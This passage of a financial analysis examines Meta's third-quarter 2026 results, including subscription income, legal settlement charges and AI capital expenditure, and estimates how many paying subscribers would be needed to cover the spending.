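Meta's accounts give a rough upper limit for total subscription income. The company has counted Meta Verified subscriptions in its apps' "other revenue", and presumably does the same with Meta One. Longport's *Meta Platforms (META) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives other revenue of $690 million and advertising revenue of $50.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025. A year later Meta showed 10% more ads at prices 14% higher, which implies advertising revenue of about $62.8 billion. Jeong (2026), in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*, gives the apps' total revenue as $64.16 billion, which leaves roughly $1.3 billion for other revenue.

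Because Meta rounds its growth rates, the remainder could be between about $0.8 billion and $1.9 billion. The fees businesses pay to message on WhatsApp were already above $500 million a quarter at the end of 2025. If those fees have not fallen since, Meta's app subscriptions together brought in less than about $1.4 billion in the quarter, or 2% of its revenue. The quarter included only 16 days of worldwide Meta One sales.

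### The third quarter with and without the legal settlement

Meta (2026) reported that its revenue for July to September rose 26%, while its costs rose 68% and its operating income fell 37%. AI does not account for the whole fall in profit, because nearly half of the increase in costs came from legal expenses. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, puts the charge for settling cases about teenagers' mental health at $9.89 billion.

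Taking out that charge changes the picture considerably:

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026, as reported | Third quarter 2026, without the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion (up 26%) | $64.6 billion (up 26%) |
| Costs | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion (up 68%) | $41.7 billion (up 36%) |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion (down 37%) | $22.9 billion (up 11%) |
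| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the halving of the margin to the legal payments. They account for about 15 of the 20 percentage points. The other five points reflect other costs, which rose by about $11 billion, a faster rate than revenue. AI is probably a large part of that increase, but the total also includes costs across the rest of the company, such as salaries and marketing.

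The settlement also affects Meta's expense forecast. In July, Meta (2026) expected to spend $165–169 billion in 2026, including $2.4 billion of legal charges from the second quarter. In October it raised the range by $10 billion, to $175–179 billion. The increase is almost exactly the size of the settlement charge, so it is weak evidence that AI had become more expensive than Meta expected in July, although *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) lists it among the spending plans that worried investors.

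More legal costs may follow. Hours before Meta published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a case about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta plans to appeal the penalty, which is about 40 times the annual subscription income that the outside estimate implies.

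### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or money spent on long-lived assets, is a better measure of Meta's investment in AI. Most of it goes on data centres and chips, and it excludes legal settlements. Gerut puts the total at $34.9 billion for the third quarter, compared with $31 billion in the second and $19.4 billion a year earlier. The figure includes repayments of principal on finance leases, long leases that work much like loans to buy equipment.

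Meta has narrowed its forecast for 2026 twice by raising the bottom of the range:

| When Meta gave the forecast | Capital expenditure for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spring | $125 billion to $145 billion |
| July | $130 billion to $145 billion |
| October | $135 billion to $145 billion |

The Straits Times describes the July change as an increase from $130 billion to $145 billion, but those were the two ends of the range. The top had been $145 billion since the spring.

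Meta had spent a little over $85 billion by the end of September. To reach even the low end of its forecast, it would have to spend nearly $50 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than in any earlier quarter of 2026.

There does not appear to be an official figure for 2027. Xu reports in *Meta三季报前瞻* that Justin Post, a Bank of America analyst, expected Meta to describe its 2027 plans only in general terms on the October call. Other signs suggest that spending will rise. Moadel notes that a filing on 22 October showed that Meta's future spending commitments, mostly for computing power and data-centre leases, were well above their July level. Gerut cites a forecast by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that infrastructure spending across the technology industry will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027.

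The spending has used up the cash that Meta's advertising business generates. Free cash flow, the money left after running the company and paying for new equipment, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. According to Yang in *Meta大涨！Q3营收超预期，上调AI资本开支，拟发行无投票权新股*, this was the first negative figure since Meta went public, though analysts had expected a larger shortfall, of $9.4 billion. Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

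### Subscription income as a share of revenue

Instagram's daily sales of $1.2 million and Facebook's of $528,000 add up to $1.73 million, or about $630 million a year at that rate. The daily total is about 0.25% of Meta's revenue, which averaged $702 million a day in the third quarter.

If the estimate does not already subtract store commissions, and the stores keep 30%, Meta would receive about $440 million a year.

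Either amount is hard to notice in Meta's results. The company expects fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. At the September rate, the two apps would contribute about $160 million, roughly a twentieth of the forecast's $3 billion range.

### How many subscribers would pay for the equipment?

Another way to compare the two is to ask how many people would have to buy Premium to cover a year's capital expenditure:

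subscribers needed = spending ÷ (12 × monthly price × (1 − store commission))

The commission depends on the store and on how long someone has subscribed. Apple has traditionally kept 30% of a subscription in its first year and 15% after that, while Google's usual rate for subscriptions has been 15%. Rates now vary between countries, and Meta has not disclosed what it pays. At $19.99 a month, the results are:

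| Store commission | What Meta keeps per subscriber per year | Subscribers needed for $135 billion | Subscribers needed for $145 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $239.88 | 563 million | 604 million |
| 15% | $203.90 | 662 million | 711 million |
| 30% | $167.92 | 804 million | 864 million |

According to Yang, 3.64 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day. Between 15% and 24% of them would have to subscribe to Premium to cover Meta's AI spending. With the $7.99 Core plan and a 30% commission, Meta would need about 2.1 billion subscribers to cover $140 billion, which is more than half of its daily users.

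These totals show the difference in scale, but they are not targets for Meta. Most of the equipment will last several years, and Meta also uses it to choose ads and posts, which already bring in money.

Suppose, using two invented assumptions, that the equipment lasts five years and that a tenth of it serves features people pay for. This year's $140 billion would then come to $28 billion a year, and subscriptions would have to cover $2.8 billion of that. At a 30% commission, fewer than 17 million Premium subscribers would be enough. Meta had close to that many subscriptions and trials in September, although most were probably for much cheaper plans.

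That result is too favorable to Meta if it keeps spending at the same rate. In the second year it would be paying for two years' worth of equipment, and by the fifth year for five. The annual cost would then be $140 billion, and covering the subscribers' one-tenth share, $14 billion, would take about 83 million Premium subscribers. The number of subscribers needed therefore depends much more on how Meta divides the cost between ads and subscriptions, and on how long the spending continues, than on the exact commission.

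### The case that subscriptions could matter

Reuters lists two reasons for launching the subscriptions: Meta's vast user base and the chance to earn money from something other than ads. If 1% of daily users bought Core, they would pay about $3.5 billion a year before commissions, more than Meta's "other revenue" in 2025.

Subscriptions also renew automatically, so income from them would probably fall more slowly than advertising income in a recession. Companies can cut their advertising budgets within days, but many people keep paying for small subscriptions they hardly use.

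Business plans could add substantial income with far fewer customers. Advanced starts at $49.99 a month, and Ammon News reports that Expert starts at $149. A million businesses on Advanced would pay about $600 million a year, nearly as much as the outside estimate for Instagram and Facebook.

The bank BNP Paribas forecasts that subscriptions will add $13.5 billion to Meta's revenue by 2028, and the investment firm Truist estimates $20 billion by 2030. If BNP Paribas means $13.5 billion a year, Meta would need about 141 million Core subscribers. That is only 3.9% of its current daily users, but the September rate would have to grow more than 20-fold in about two years. One quick burst of sales in September is not enough evidence to expect that growth.

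Truist has separately estimated that Muse could bring in about $28.5 billion by 2030, according to Yang. Adding this to the $20 billion forecast could count some income twice, because Muse also sells subscriptions.

### The case that they will stay small

Moadel argues that Meta has to fund its data centres through its own apps and new products. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, can rent computing power to other businesses and share the cost with them. Meta has started selling its AI models to companies, but that business is very new. Moadel's description is accurate for now, so advertising is paying for the equipment.

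Moadel also links these spending plans to a 3% fall in Meta's shares on the morning of 22 October. The evidence for this link is weaker, because a fund that tracks large technology companies was down about 2% at the same time, and Meta's shares had risen after the previous evening's results.

Even successful subscriptions would bring in far less than advertising. Meta's revenue in the third quarter was $13.4 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, almost as much as BNP Paribas expects subscriptions to add by 2028. A 1% increase in one quarter's revenue is worth about $650 million, slightly more than a year of app sales at the September rate. Zuckerberg made the same point to investors in January.

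Appfigures estimated that ChatGPT's app earned $174 million after fees in September 2025, more than three times the monthly equivalent of the estimate for Instagram and Facebook a year later. TikTok, the highest-earning app in the world that month, made $315 million. At that rate, it would make about $3.8 billion in a year, less than 3% of Meta's capital expenditure for 2026. ChatGPT's total income is higher than its app income because people can also subscribe on the web, but Meta still relies mainly on the app stores.

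Free alternatives make it harder to find paying customers. People who reach Meta AI's free limit on images can wait a day or use a rival's free allowance. Yang also cites polls showing low public acceptance of AI assistants.

Heavy users may also bring in little profit. In the example with 17 million Premium subscribers, Meta keeps $167.92 a year from each. If each used $5 of computing power a month (another invented figure), Meta would have $107.92 left and would need about 26 million subscribers to pay for the same equipment. Usage allowances limit this problem, and Meta told TechCrunch that they could vary with "country, surface and system conditions", so it can reduce them when computing power is short. An Instagram Plus subscriber costs far less to serve, so Meta may make more profit from a subscriber to the $3.99 app plan than from some subscribers to the $19.99 AI plan.

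Muse has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Post expected it to use a lot of computing in the near term, before it brought in revenue directly. Savita Subramanian, a strategist at the same bank, pointed out that analysts assume in their models that AI revenue will catch up with the big technology companies' capital expenditure in the second half of 2027.
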